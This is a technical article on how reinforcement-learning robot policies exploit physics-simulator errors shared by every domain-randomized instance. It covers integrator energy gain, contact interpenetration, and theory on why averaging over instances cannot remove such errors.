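# Reinforcement learning agents that exploit simulator errors which randomization does not remove

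## Simulators, randomized training and errors common to every instance

A robot simulator is a program that predicts how a robot and the objects around it will move. Engineers use simulators to train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. This can take millions of attempts, which would wear out a real robot. A simulator can run thousands of copies of the robot at once, and falls do no damage. Training produces a policy, the learned rule that maps the robot's observations to its actions. Engineers then load the policy onto the real robot.

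Every simulator is an approximation, so a policy trains under conditions somewhat different from those it will face in use. The usual protection is domain randomization, which trains the policy on many copies of the simulator, each with randomly drawn values for properties such as mass and friction, so that success cannot depend on one particular set of values. Some errors, however, are the same in every copy. Two solid bodies may sink into each other, or a collision may add energy, whatever the mass and friction. Randomization does not stop a policy from learning to depend on such an error, and a policy that does so fails on a real robot.

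### One step of a physics engine

The core of a simulator is its physics engine, which stores the position and velocity of every body and advances them by a short interval, the timestep. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) used a timestep of 2 milliseconds to train a robot arm to push a puck across a table. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 8 milliseconds for a five-fingered hand that turns a block. Both used the MuJoCo engine, whose documentation (*Computation*) divides each step into 26 stages, three of which matter most here.

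The engine first finds the contacts, the places where bodies touch or overlap. Comparing detailed surfaces would be slow, so it compares simplified ones. MuJoCo replaces each detailed mesh with its convex hull, the tightest shape around it that has no hollows. A cup is therefore treated as solid unless the user builds it from several convex pieces. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for training robot hands, gives the example of a hull that fills a cavity and keeps a fingertip away from a surface it should reach.

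Next come the contact forces. A contact can push but not pull, friction resists sliding only up to a limit, and in a grasp each force alters what the others have to be. The contact solver looks for forces that satisfy all the contacts together, usually by repeated correction that stops after a limited number of passes. For a typical robot, according to MuJoCo's documentation, ten passes of one common method come practically as close as anyone needs to the exact answer of the engine's own equations. The acceleration then follows from Newton's second law, which for a jointed robot reads

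a = M⁻¹(τ + F − c)

where M is the robot's inertia, τ the forces from motors, springs and the like, F the contact forces as they act on the joints, and c the combined effect of gravity and rotation.

Last, the integrator turns the acceleration into new velocities and positions. The standard rule, with h for the timestep, is

v(t+h) = v(t) + h·a(t)

x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t+h)

and the whole cycle starts again. A body moving at one metre per second with a timestep of 8 milliseconds jumps 8 millimetres between updates, and the usual kind of engine checks for contact only at the two ends of the jump. Nor is this layout peculiar to MuJoCo. Genesis World's *Theory and Modeling*, the documentation of a newer engine, divides a rigid-body step into the same layers of dynamics, collision detection and constraint solving.

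Approximate contact solving leaves simulated solid bodies overlapping by a distance called interpenetration. A small overlap is not necessarily an error. MuJoCo's developers point out that all real materials deform under load, so a small overlap can represent that deformation, as when a fingertip is squashed. It is an error when the overlap is greater than the material could deform.

### The training loop

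Training runs the physics step inside a second loop, in which a policy chooses actions and receives rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a neural network as the policy. It received the positions of the fingertips and the block, and output target angles for the hand's joints. The engine held each action for 80 milliseconds, or ten physics steps. The reward was the angle by which the block had turned towards its target orientation, plus 5 points for reaching the target and minus 20 for dropping the block.

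The sum of the rewards over one run, with later rewards counting slightly less, is the return. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, write the expected return of a policy as

J(θ, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, ξ for the simulator's physical parameters, r₀, r₁, … for the rewards at successive moments, and γ for a discount factor just below 1. The training program runs the current policy many times and records each run as a rollout. It estimates which actions led to a better return than average, changes θ to make those actions more likely, and repeats. To train the hand's policy, 384 machines produced about two years of simulated experience every hour.

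This way of training has since become routine. In Abuelsamen's survey, 60 of the 113 methods learn from a reward, and 49 name proximal policy optimization, the algorithm used to train the block-turning hand. The median number of simulated environments run in parallel is 8,192 among the 32 papers that report it.

The training loop measures success only by simulated return and never compares a rollout with reality. If a motion that no real hand could make raises the return, the update makes that motion more frequent, just as it would a good grasp.

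### Randomizing the simulator

Domain randomization changes what the loop maximizes. The target is no longer the return in one simulator but the average over a range of them:

J(θ) = E[ J(θ, ξ) ], with ξ drawn at random from a distribution p(ξ)

Each draw of ξ gives one instance of the simulator. Developers normally draw once at the start of a run and keep those values until it ends. Muratore and colleagues illustrate the practical reason with a stack of cubes. If the cubes change size during a run but stay in the same positions, they either lose contact or overlap.

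The same review traces domain randomization to work in 1995, before it had that name, that added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. It became popular in 2017 with *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, in which Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lights and camera positions. The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They argued that with enough variety in training, the real world may look like just another variation. In the same year, Peng and colleagues applied the approach to physics instead of appearance, randomizing 95 parameters for the puck-pushing arm. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a later robot hand that manipulated a real Rubik's Cube after training in which the random ranges grew as the policy improved.

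The hand of Andrychowicz and colleagues gives a good picture of what developers vary and what they leave alone:

| Part of the simulation | Treatment across instances |
|---|---|
| Masses of the object and the robot's links | × 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Surface friction | × 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Joint damping | × 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Object size | × 0.95 to 1.05 |
| Action delay | None or 80 ms, at random for each actuator |
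| Sensor noise on positions | Standard deviations of 1 to 5 mm |
| Appearance (for a separate vision network) | Random colours, lights and camera positions |
| Contact model | Rigid bodies in every instance |
| Contact solver and integrator | The same in every instance |
| Physics timestep | 8 ms plus a small random extra |

The last row is an unusual and limited exception. The random addition to each timestep averaged between 0.1 and 0.8 milliseconds, depending on the instance, and could only lengthen the step, so no instance ran with a timestep shorter than 8 milliseconds. Peng and colleagues also list a random "timestep", but they mean the time between two actions, which represents the delay of a real controller. Recent lists of randomized parameters are similar. *TopoRetarget* (2026), which trains hands to reproduce human manipulation, lists masses, friction, actuator gains, joint damping,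 sensor errors and delays of up to two control steps.

A developer can draw an object's mass from a range because it is a number in a file. The form of the contact law, the simplification of shapes and the integrator's update rule are part of the program itself, and changing them may slow training or require another engine. Muratore and colleagues note that some teams also randomize parameters inside the contact model. In an engine with soft contacts, a random contact stiffness changes how far two bodies overlap, but they still overlap.

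### Shared artifacts and exploits

A shared artifact is a departure from real physics present in every randomized instance. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward in simulation because of an artifact and would not earn it in reality.

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm has to put a peg into a hole, and its reward grows with the depth of the peg. Because of a simulator error, the peg slides through the wall of the hole if the arm presses it hard enough against the wall. The developers randomize the peg's mass and friction over wide ranges, but the error remains in every instance. Lining the peg up with the opening is difficult and sometimes fails, while pressing it through the wall always works, so the policy with the highest average return learns to press. That policy fails on a real workbench because the peg jams against the metal.

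The passage through the wall is the shared artifact, which the agent exploits by pressing. Developers of real assembly tasks already guard against something similar. Abuelsamen reports that NVIDIA's benchmark code measures the overlap in each environment and reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre.

An artifact can also work against a policy. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes simulated benchmark runs in which the robot puts an object down correctly and a false contact then throws it out of place. Such an artifact distorts the measurement, but no behaviour benefits from it. Reinforcement learning is a special case because it searches for behaviour that earns more reward, and this search favours errors that help the policy. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) calls this problem model exploitation and defines it as training that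 finds the region where the simulator "is wrong in the policy's favour". Such exploits are closely related to specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what the designers intended.

Roboticists adopted domain randomization partly because they knew agents could exploit simulator errors. Peng and colleagues justified their method partly by observing that learned policies are "prone to exploiting idiosyncrasies of the simulator". Randomization is a sensible answer to idiosyncrasies that differ from one instance to the next, because a trick that works at only one friction value adds little to the average reward. Randomizing friction does not discourage the peg's trick, which works at every value.

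### Three failures that look alike on a robot

When a policy succeeds in simulation but fails on hardware, engineers call the difference in performance the sim-to-real gap. The failed run alone rarely shows the cause. A jammed peg, for example, has at least three possible causes, which require different fixes.

One kind of simulator error is a wrong parameter value. Muratore and colleagues observe that if the simulator has too little friction, the policy may learn motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving. Engineers can address the cause by measuring the real friction, or by widening the randomized friction range until it includes the true value.

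An effect that the simulator omits is also an error common to every randomized instance. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a battery, whose voltage drops under load so that the motors lose torque. Most simulators don't model the battery, and no value of their existing parameters reproduces this effect exactly. Developers therefore have to add a model of the effect or train with disturbances that roughly imitate it. Andrychowicz and colleagues did both for their robot hand, adding a simple model of slack in the tendons and applying small random forces to the object.

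The remaining explanation is an exploit, a behaviour that would earn no reward on any physically possible robot, such as pressing a peg through solid metal. By contrast, a policy trained with the wrong friction would work on a machine that had that friction, and a policy trained without a battery model would work on one with a very good power supply. These policies are merely fragile outside their training simulator.

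The three cases can overlap. A policy can exploit an omission, for instance when simulated motors respond instantly and it earns its reward by shaking a joint faster than any real motor could. Which case applies therefore depends on how the policy earned its reward as well as on which error the simulator contains. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends sending identical commands to the simulator and the hardware and comparing the responses. This locates a mismatch in the dynamics, but a mismatch can occur in all three cases, so developers also have to check the simulated rollout to see whether the policy earned its reward through a motion that solid bodies cannot make.

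An exploit can be dangerous on hardware because commands that met no resistance in simulation, such as full force against a wall that gave way, drive real motors into a solid object or a person. The simulated score does not reveal this danger, since the exploit raised it. Aljalbout and colleagues caution that transferring such policies can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

Several kinds of evidence show how policies learn to exploit errors shared by every simulator instance, and what the consequences are. Theoretical work establishes what averaging over instances can correct, and numerical analysis locates the errors that engines make. Case reports describe exploits that developers found by accident. Experiments go further by changing the engine that a trained policy runs in, or by running the same policy in simulation and on a robot. Researchers have also audited neural-network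 simulators trained on recorded data and surveyed what research teams check before deployment.

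## Theory: why averaging over randomized instances keeps a shared error

Pressing the peg through the wall of its hole earns the same false reward in every randomized instance, so averaging over more instances cannot remove that reward.

### Splitting the error in a simulated return

Write R(θ) for the return that a policy with adjustable numbers θ would earn on the real robot. In a simulator instance with parameters ξ, the same policy earns

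J(θ, ξ) = R(θ) + S(θ) + V(θ, ξ)

S(θ) is the policy's average error over all the instances that the randomization can produce. V(θ, ξ) is the rest of the error in a particular instance, and it averages to zero over all instances. An artifact that adds the same false reward in every instance adds only to S, while one that exists in only some instances adds to both S and V.

Training on n randomly drawn instances maximizes the average of their returns:

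Ĵₙ(θ) = R(θ) + S(θ) + average of V(θ, ξ₁), …, V(θ, ξₙ)

For any one policy, the typical size of the last term shrinks as 1/√n, so averaging over a hundred instances instead of one cuts it to a tenth, but S(θ) does not depend on n.

A shared error does no harm if it is the same for every policy, because adding five points to every score leaves the ranking as it was. The harm comes from differences between policies. Suppose that training on very many instances finds the policy θ̂ with the highest R + S, while θ* is the policy that would do best on the real robot. Then

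R(θ̂) + S(θ̂) ≥ R(θ*) + S(θ*)

and therefore

S(θ̂) − S(θ*) ≥ R(θ*) − R(θ̂) ≥ 0

So the shared error raises the simulated return of the chosen policy at least as much as that of the policy with the highest real return. The loss in real return from this choice can equal but not exceed the difference between the two policies' errors.

S can be large without an exploit. A friction range that lies wholly below the true value adds to it, and so does a missing battery model. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes a four-legged robot for which randomized dynamics were not enough until the engineers improved their model of the motors. They then randomized only the remaining uncertainty, so better modelling reduced S and randomization was left to handle V. Domain randomization can reduce the part of a reality gap that the randomized parameters control, so the statement by Aljalbout and colleagues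 that it "can reduce all kinds of reality gaps" does not extend to an artifact that no randomized parameter controls.

Statisticians call the general problem the winner's curse. Whoever picks the option with the best estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) makes the same split into true value and bias, and gives an example in which the estimate for the chosen option is all bias. The benefit of a treatment rises steadily with its strength, peaks just short of the maximum, then drops to zero. An analyst fits a straight line to unlimited data without noise. If the peak is at 99% of the maximum strength, the line's typical error is only about 6% of the peak benefit. But the line is highest at the maximum, so the analyst chooses that strength, expects 99.5% of the peak benefit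 and gets none. Checking the choice against a line fitted to separate data would not reveal the error, because the second line would be the same as the first.

Testing a policy in fresh instances of the simulator that trained it can reveal that the policy overfit the training instances, but the fresh instances still contain any error that all instances share. A simulator's accuracy on most motions doesn't offer much protection either, since the optimizer may settle on the few motions where the simulator is badly wrong.

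### Simulation optimization bias

The varying part V also makes simulated scores too high, and here more instances do help. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this overestimate the simulation optimization bias. With J(θ) for the average return over the whole distribution of instances, they define it as

bias = E[ max Ĵₙ(θ) ] − max J(θ)

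where each maximum runs over all policies and E averages over the possible samples of n instances. The left-hand term is the score that the winner of training gets on its own training sample. The right-hand term is the best score that any policy could get over the full distribution.

The bias is never negative. For any fixed policy θ, the highest score in every sample is at least Ĵₙ(θ), so the expected highest score is at least the expectation of Ĵₙ(θ). That expectation equals J(θ), because the instances are random draws from the distribution. This holds for every θ, including the one with the highest J, so the expected highest score is at least the highest J. The result is a case of Jensen's inequality applied to a maximum.

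In a hypothetical example, half of all floors are slippery. One gait scores 2 on slippery floors and 0 on rough ones, and another does the reverse, so each averages 1 across all floors. On a single sampled floor, one gait always scores 2, which overestimates its average by 1. The expected overestimate for the higher-scoring gait falls to 0.5 with two sampled floors, 0.375 with four, and about 0.08 with a hundred.

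Muratore and colleagues prove that adding an instance never increases the bias. The average score over n + 1 instances equals the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave one instance out. A single policy has to serve all these smaller samples, while a separate policy chosen for each could do at least as well. The expected highest score for n + 1 instances is therefore no greater than for n. Their example is a person in a catapult who does not know whether the planet is Mars or Venus and sets the spring to keep the flight low. After 30 sampled situations, the bias was still about 0.9 metres of height.

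### A stopping rule based on the bias

Nobody can compute the bias directly, since that would take the best policy over infinitely many instances. Muratore and colleagues estimate a related quantity instead, the return that a policy gives up compared with the best one available. Their training program, SPOTA (Simulation-based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment), works as follows:

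1. Draw a set of instances and train a candidate policy on it.
2. Draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate.
3. Run the candidate and each reference in that reference's own training instances, with the same starting states and sensor noise, and record how much better the reference does.
4. Resample these differences many times to find an upper confidence limit on their average.
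5. Stop if the limit is below a threshold set in advance. Otherwise repeat with larger samples.

Each reference has an advantage because it trained on the instances used for the comparison. A candidate that performs nearly as well has probably not adapted too closely to its own sample. Sometimes a reference does worse than the candidate even on these instances, since reinforcement learning does not reliably find the best policy. The program then looks for another reference that does better in that instance, and counts the difference as zero if there is none. The method needs extra computing time because every round trains all the references as well as the candidate.

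The team tested the resulting policies on two real machines, a plate that tilts to centre a ball and a cart that balances a pole. Policies from randomized training mostly worked on both, while those trained on a single simulator failed in all but two runs with the ball and in every run with the pole. All the policies fell further short of their simulated performance on the cart than on the plate. The team attributed this to effects missing from the simulator, such as wear in a plastic gear. The stopping rule could not have detected this omission, since every candidate and reference had trained without the wear.

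The same applies to exploits. The 2019 paper introduces the bias to describe how optimizers exploit modelling errors, but its formula compares two simulated returns, and S is part of both. If the peg can pass through the wall in every instance, the candidate and each reference all learn to press. They score the same, so the estimated gap is zero, which is the best possible result, and training stops. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their method assumes the training distribution covers the target, which nobody can guarantee for a real system.

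Muratore and colleagues' later review of randomized simulation lists measures that avoid this assumption by using data from the real robot. One is the correlation between policies' scores in simulation and in reality. A correlation near zero suggests that the agent exploited the simulator. Such measures can detect a shared error, but only after someone has run the policies on hardware.

### An exploit against an honest policy

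In a hypothetical example, an honest policy lines the peg up with the hole and earns a return of 1 in every simulated instance and on the real robot. An exploiting policy presses the peg through the wall. It earns 1.5 in instances with the artifact, because pressing is quicker, and 0 in instances where the wall holds. It also earns 0 on the real robot, because the real wall holds.

If a share p of the instances contain the artifact, the honest policy averages 1 and the exploit averages 1.5 × p. The exploit has the higher average when p is greater than two thirds.

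| Share of instances with the artifact | Exploit's average return | Winner over all instances | Winner's simulated return minus its real return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | Honest policy | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | Honest policy | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | Exploit | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | Exploit | 1.35 |
| 1 | 1.5 | Exploit | 1.5 |

When the artifact exists in half of the instances, a large sample protects the developer. The exploit wins in half of samples with one instance, about 17% with ten, about 2% with thirty, and fewer than one in a thousand with a hundred. The simulation optimization bias measures this improvement.

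When every instance contains the artifact, each gives the same two scores, 1 and 1.5, so the exploit has the higher average however many instances are sampled. The simulation optimization bias is zero because the sample optimum and the optimum over the whole distribution are both 1.5. The exploit's simulated return still exceeds its real return by 1.5 at any sample size.

The threshold of two thirds depends on the reward. An exploit with a reward of 3 would have a higher average reward than honest success above a share of one third, whereas an exploit rewarded no more than honest success could not do better at any share below 1. Rewarding success without adding reward for speed or force thus gives some protection against artifacts that exist in only part of the distribution. Training on the worst instances instead of the average, which the review by Muratore and colleagues also covers, gives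 some protection too. If training counts only each policy's worst tenth of instances, the exploit needs a share of about 0.97 to do better than honest success. Neither measure helps at a share of 1, because the exploit then works in every instance.

Randomization itself can produce shares between 0 and 1. According to the same review, very low masses make the equations of motion harder to integrate stably and may require a different integrator. An artifact caused by that instability would exist only in the instances that drew a light body.

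### Policies with memory

So far, each policy has behaved the same way in every instance. A policy with memory can do better, because it can react to what has happened earlier in the run. It might press the peg gently against the wall, feel whether the wall gives way, and then choose between the exploit and the honest method. If the test costs nothing, it averages

1.5 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 0.5 × p

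which beats the honest policy at any share above zero. If the test costs 0.1 of return, the share has to exceed 0.2. Randomization can thus leave an exploit in the policy even when the artifact is rare.

On the real robot, the wall does not give way, so the policy may fall back on the honest method, which it practised in the instances without the artifact, and earn close to 1. Whether it does depends on the cue it uses to detect the artifact. If most instances with the artifact also had low friction, the policy might treat low friction as the signal and press hard on a slippery real part. If the artifact exists in every instance, training gives the policy no reason to learn either the test for the artifact or the honest method.

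Memory is also central to the main theoretical guarantee for domain randomization. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds. Each run takes place in one of them, and the policy does not know which. They assume that training finds the policy with memory that has the highest average return, and ask how far it falls short of the best possible policy in the real world. With at most one point of reward per step, the shortfall over H steps could be as large as H. They prove that it grows no faster than

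D · √( M³ · H · log(MH) )

where D limits the expected number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. The shortfall per step therefore shrinks towards zero in long runs. If the worlds differ clearly from one another, the total grows only with powers of the logarithm of H. Without memory, the policy could not work out which world it was in, and the shortfall could keep growing in proportion to H.

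In the proof, Chen and colleagues first construct a policy that uses its early steps to identify which world it is in and then acts well there, losing at most C in any of the M worlds. The policy that performs best on average therefore also has an average loss of at most C. Each world makes up 1/M of that average and no loss is negative, so the loss in any single world is at most M × C. This bound applies to reality if reality is one of the M worlds.

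Chen and colleagues assume that the real world is among the simulated instances. They justify this by noting that developers calibrate the simulator before randomization until its random variations cover those of the real world. Calibration can do this for friction or mass, but when every instance shares an artifact, none of them matches the real world. In the peg example with a share of 1, the exploiting policy is optimal in every simulated world, so its shortfall is zero in simulation but 1 in reality. The theorem does not apply to this case because its assumption fails.

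The dependence is easier to see in the version for infinitely many instances, where the main term of the upper bound has the probability of drawing an instance close to reality as its denominator. As that probability falls, the bound grows, and at zero it is undefined. The survey *World Models* (2026) summarizes the result as success "under mild distributional coverage conditions", but an artifact shared by all instances violates the coverage condition.

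Chen and colleagues also show that without the requirement that every state be reachable from every other, the shortfall can again grow in proportion to H. A robot arm can usually return to an earlier position, but it cannot repair a peg it has cracked. A policy that has to test the wall to find out which world it is in may therefore fail before it can use what it learns.

### Real data and disagreement between instances

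Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse methods that fit the distribution of simulator parameters to recorded data from the real robot before training starts. They prove that with enough data the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters, again assuming that one of the simulator's possible instances matches reality. If none does, fitting selects the parameters that make the recorded motions most likely under the faulty engine, without correcting the engine's error.

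The fault may not show up in the recordings. Fickinger and colleagues note that no method can tell apart parameters that predict the same outcomes for every situation in the data. If the robot never pressed a peg hard against a wall while recording, a simulator with solid walls and one that lets the peg pass through them could fit the data equally well. Reinforcement learning then tries motions that the recordings do not cover.

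As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, prove that even a very small shared error can defeat randomization when a safety limit applies. In their example, a robot has two actions. Each may lead to a state that brings both reward and danger, and every simulated instance understates the probability of reaching it by the same small amount. With an understatement of 5 percentage points, the figures are:

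| Action | Probability in every instance | Probability in reality | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolder action | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| Safer action | 50% | 55% | 55% |

Training picks the bolder action, which earns more and just meets the limit in simulation. In reality the action breaks the limit, because the simulated instances share an error that understates the risk. The instances are all alike, so no choice of training distribution changes the outcome. The policy is unsafe, but it is not an exploit, since the action earns its reward in reality as well.

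As and colleagues propose penalizing actions whose outcomes differ between instances. Their program simulates the next moment in several instances and adds the variance of the results to the policy's safety cost. The resulting policies stayed within their safety limits on two real robots. But the variance measures how strongly a prediction depends on the randomized parameters, and As and colleagues note that it works best as a substitute for the true error when reality is close to the simulated instances. If the wall gives way in every instance, the predictions match and the artifact adds nothing to the penalty. Neural networks in an ensemble can share errors in the same way.

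### Jakobi's answer: leave nothing constant

Jakobi's (1997) proposal in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* addresses the cause of the same problem in controllers improved by artificial evolution instead of reinforcement learning. Selection favoured whatever scored well in the simulator.

Jakobi divides a simulation into two parts. The base set consists of the real interactions that the task needs, such as the way wheels respond to motor signals. Implementation aspects are everything else that a controller could come to depend on, and they exist only because the program has to put something there. Jakobi recommends varying the base set a little from trial to trial, so that controllers tolerate its inaccuracies, and varying the implementation aspects much more, so that they become useless to a controller. A controller that succeeds in trial after trial then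 cannot be relying on them. Most robotics teams today randomize masses and friction, which corresponds to the small variation Jakobi recommends for the base set.

One of Jakobi's experiments applied the stronger instruction. A small wheeled robot had to drive down a corridor, notice which side a light shone on, and turn to that side at a T-junction. The simulation was about 300 lines of code and contained no junction. When the robot reached the end of one corridor, the program moved it into the middle of another, facing the wall. The robot then had a solid wall behind it, where a real maze has an opening. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. Controllers that succeeded reliably in this crude simulation also worked on the real robot.

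Adding noise is not enough by itself. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and colleagues gave the simulator more noise than the real robot experiences. Some controllers evolved to use the extra noise, so they scored well in simulation but failed on the robot. The noise changed from moment to moment, but it was present in every trial, so it was a shared artifact. Jakobi concluded that there must be "nothing that all instances of a particular implementation aspect have in common".

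Jakobi expects reliable controllers to outscore unreliable ones in the long run, but in the peg example, an exploit that scores 1.5 in 70% of trials and nothing in the others still has a higher average than the reliable controller. Variation removes an exploit only if it makes the exploit fail often enough to outweigh the gain when it works. A controller with memory may also use the exploit only in the trials where it works.

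Jakobi's rule is very hard to follow in a modern physics engine. Developers would have to vary the simplified collision shapes, the contact law, the contact solver, the integrator and the timestep, all of which normally stay fixed or nearly fixed. The variations would also have to make the exploit fail in some instances. If the peg slips through a wall at every contact stiffness in the randomized range, varying the stiffness leaves the artifact's share at 1.

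Training in several engines at once would come closer to averaging out the shared error. The review by Muratore and colleagues reports notable differences when a policy trained in the Vortex engine was run in Bullet, and vice versa. It lists solvers and contact models among the usual causes. But two engines that both check for contact only at the end of each timestep would still share that weakness. Jakobi also warns that with too much variation, no successful controller evolves.

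Developers can vary only the implementation aspects they know about. Jakobi called identifying these aspects the hardest part of making them unreliable, since most are by-products of modelling and easy to overlook.

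## Numerical analysis: where physics engines go wrong and what randomization leaves unchanged

Many of the by-products that Jakobi warned about follow directly from an engine's arithmetic, so their size can be calculated from formulas. Randomizing mass or friction has no effect on an error whose formula contains neither. If the formula contains one of them, randomizing it changes the size of the error but may never bring it to zero.

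### Energy from the integrator

A weight on a frictionless spring should oscillate for ever with constant energy. Its frequency is ω = √(k/m), where k is the spring's stiffness and m the mass. The simplest integrator, explicit Euler, computes the new position and the new velocity entirely from the old ones:

v(t+h) = v(t) − h·ω²·x(t)

x(t+h) = x(t) + h·v(t)

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting the new values into this expression makes the cross terms cancel and leaves

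E(t+h) = (1 + ω²h²)·E(t)

The energy therefore grows at every step. At ωh = 0.1, or about 63 steps per oscillation, it grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after 100 steps. A heavier weight has a smaller ω and gains energy more slowly, but the growth factor stays above 1 for any mass and does not depend on the friction coefficient.

Implicit Euler, which computes the force from the new position, divides the energy by the same factor at each step, so the oscillation dies away. The standard rule given earlier, which uses the old force but the new velocity, is known as semi-implicit or symplectic Euler. Most simulation frameworks use it, according to *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026). With this rule, the energy of the weight rises and falls a little within each oscillation but does not drift as long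 as ωh is below 2.

Some engines have sacrificed accuracy for stability. In 2015, Erez, Tassa and Todorov, in *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, reported that engines written for games added artificial damping, and that two of them, Havok and PhysX, ignored Coriolis forces, which arise when parts of a mechanism move while it rotates. Randomizing mass does not correct this omission, because the forces are missing whatever the mass.

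### A contact that returns more energy than it received

With semi-implicit Euler, the energy error cancels over a full oscillation, but a contact ends before the oscillation is complete. For example, suppose a 1 kg body hits a surface at 1 m/s, the surface acts as an undamped spring with a stiffness of 20,000 N/m, and the timestep is 1/120 of a second. Abuelsamen gives the same timestep for the Shadow Hand task in Isaac Gym, a widely used NVIDIA simulator, although Isaac Gym does not compute contacts with a simple spring. A real spring would stop the body at a depth of 7.1 mm and throw it back at 1 m/s after 22 milliseconds, which is less than three timesteps.

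If the body reaches the surface exactly at the start of a step, the simulation runs as follows, with positive numbers pointing into the surface:

| Step | Depth at start | Velocity after the step | Depth at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 mm | 1.00 m/s | 8.3 mm |
| 2 | 8.3 mm | −0.39 m/s | 5.1 mm |
| 3 | 5.1 mm | −1.24 m/s | −5.2 mm |

The spring exerts no force in the first step, because the depth is zero when the step begins. The body therefore keeps its full speed through that step and sinks deeper than a real spring would allow. In the last step the spring pushes for the full 1/120 of a second, although the body clears the surface about halfway through. The body leaves at 1.24 m/s, with 53% more kinetic energy than it had on arrival. This percentage does not depend on the impact speed, so five bounces in a row would increase the energy more than eightfold if nothing absorbed it.

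Randomizing the mass over the range that Andrychowicz and colleagues used for their robot hand, 0.5 to 1.5 times the nominal value, changes the gain but does not remove it:

| Mass | Speed on leaving | Change in kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 1.78 m/s | +216% |
| 0.8 kg | 1.19 m/s | +43% |
| 1.0 kg | 1.24 m/s | +53% |
| 1.2 kg | 1.13 m/s | +28% |
| 1.5 kg | 1.06 m/s | +13% |

In fact no mass produces a loss for a body that arrives at the start of a step. While the body is in contact, semi-implicit Euler keeps the quantity v² − ω²h·x·v + ω²x² exactly constant. On arrival x is zero, so this quantity equals the square of the arrival speed. Suppose the body ends its last step at a distance d outside the surface, with speed u. Then

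u² = (arrival speed)² + ω²·d·(h·u − d)

The body was still inside the surface one step earlier, so the distance h·u it covered in the last step is at least d. The last term therefore cannot be negative, so u cannot be less than the arrival speed. At a few masses, such as 1.39 kg, u equals the arrival speed. Friction does not affect a head-on impact.

Timing matters much more than mass. If the 1 kg body reaches the surface halfway through a step, it leaves at 0.81 m/s and loses 34% of its energy. Averaged over all possible arrival times, it gains about 6%. A body that bounces by accident would therefore show little of this error, but a policy that controls its timing can gain the full 53%. At 1 m/s, the body travels about 4 mm in half a step, so sensor noise of a few millimetres would make the timing harder to control.

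Halving the timestep cuts the energy gain from 53% to about 7%, so developers can use a shorter timestep as a test. This example is undamped and does not come from measurements of any engine. Engines normally damp contacts, which absorbs some or all of the extra energy.

### How solid bodies come to overlap

Interpenetration has several causes, which different settings control. The first is the movement of bodies between updates. With a timestep of length h, a body approaching a surface at speed v can end up as far as v·h inside it. This limit does not include mass or friction. Dojo, a research engine, avoids the problem by requiring the bodies to be apart at their next positions. Abuelsamen notes that Dojo kept a simulated robot's feet above the floor at every timestep length its developers tried.

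Most engines instead let the overlap happen and then push the bodies apart. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, the Baumgarte correction, which makes the bodies separate at a speed proportional to the depth of the overlap. This can create energy as well. If the correction is strong enough to remove the whole overlap in one step, the required speed is the depth divided by the timestep, whatever the body's mass. For a 5 mm overlap and a timestep of 1/120 of a second, that speed is 0.6 m/s, which is enough to throw the body 18 mm into the air.

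The second cause is compliance, the softness that developers choose for a contact. In MuJoCo, an object that hits fixed ground sinks in and comes out roughly according to

r″ = −b·r′ − k·r

where r is the depth of the overlap, r′ and r″ are its rate of change and acceleration, b sets the damping and k the stiffness. Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021), in *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, measured the result by throwing a simulated 10 cm cube onto the ground. They recorded the greatest depth in each throw and averaged it over the throws:

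| Stiffness k | Average greatest depth |
|---|---|
| 2,500 (close to MuJoCo's default) | 12 mm |
| 300 | 26 mm |
| 100 | 40 mm |

Even the hardest setting let the cube sink by more than a tenth of its width, whereas the deformation of a real rigid object is often too small to see. Parmar and colleagues add that widely used benchmarks often use the default stiffness instead of a value tuned for realism.

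The stiffness k in this equation is a force per metre per kilogram of mass, so a heavier cube automatically gets a stiffer spring. Randomizing the cube's mass therefore hardly changes the depth. Abuelsamen points out that an object at rest in MuJoCo also sinks under its own weight to a depth that does not depend on its mass. When a fingertip squeezes an object, however, the depth grows with the grip force, which the policy controls.

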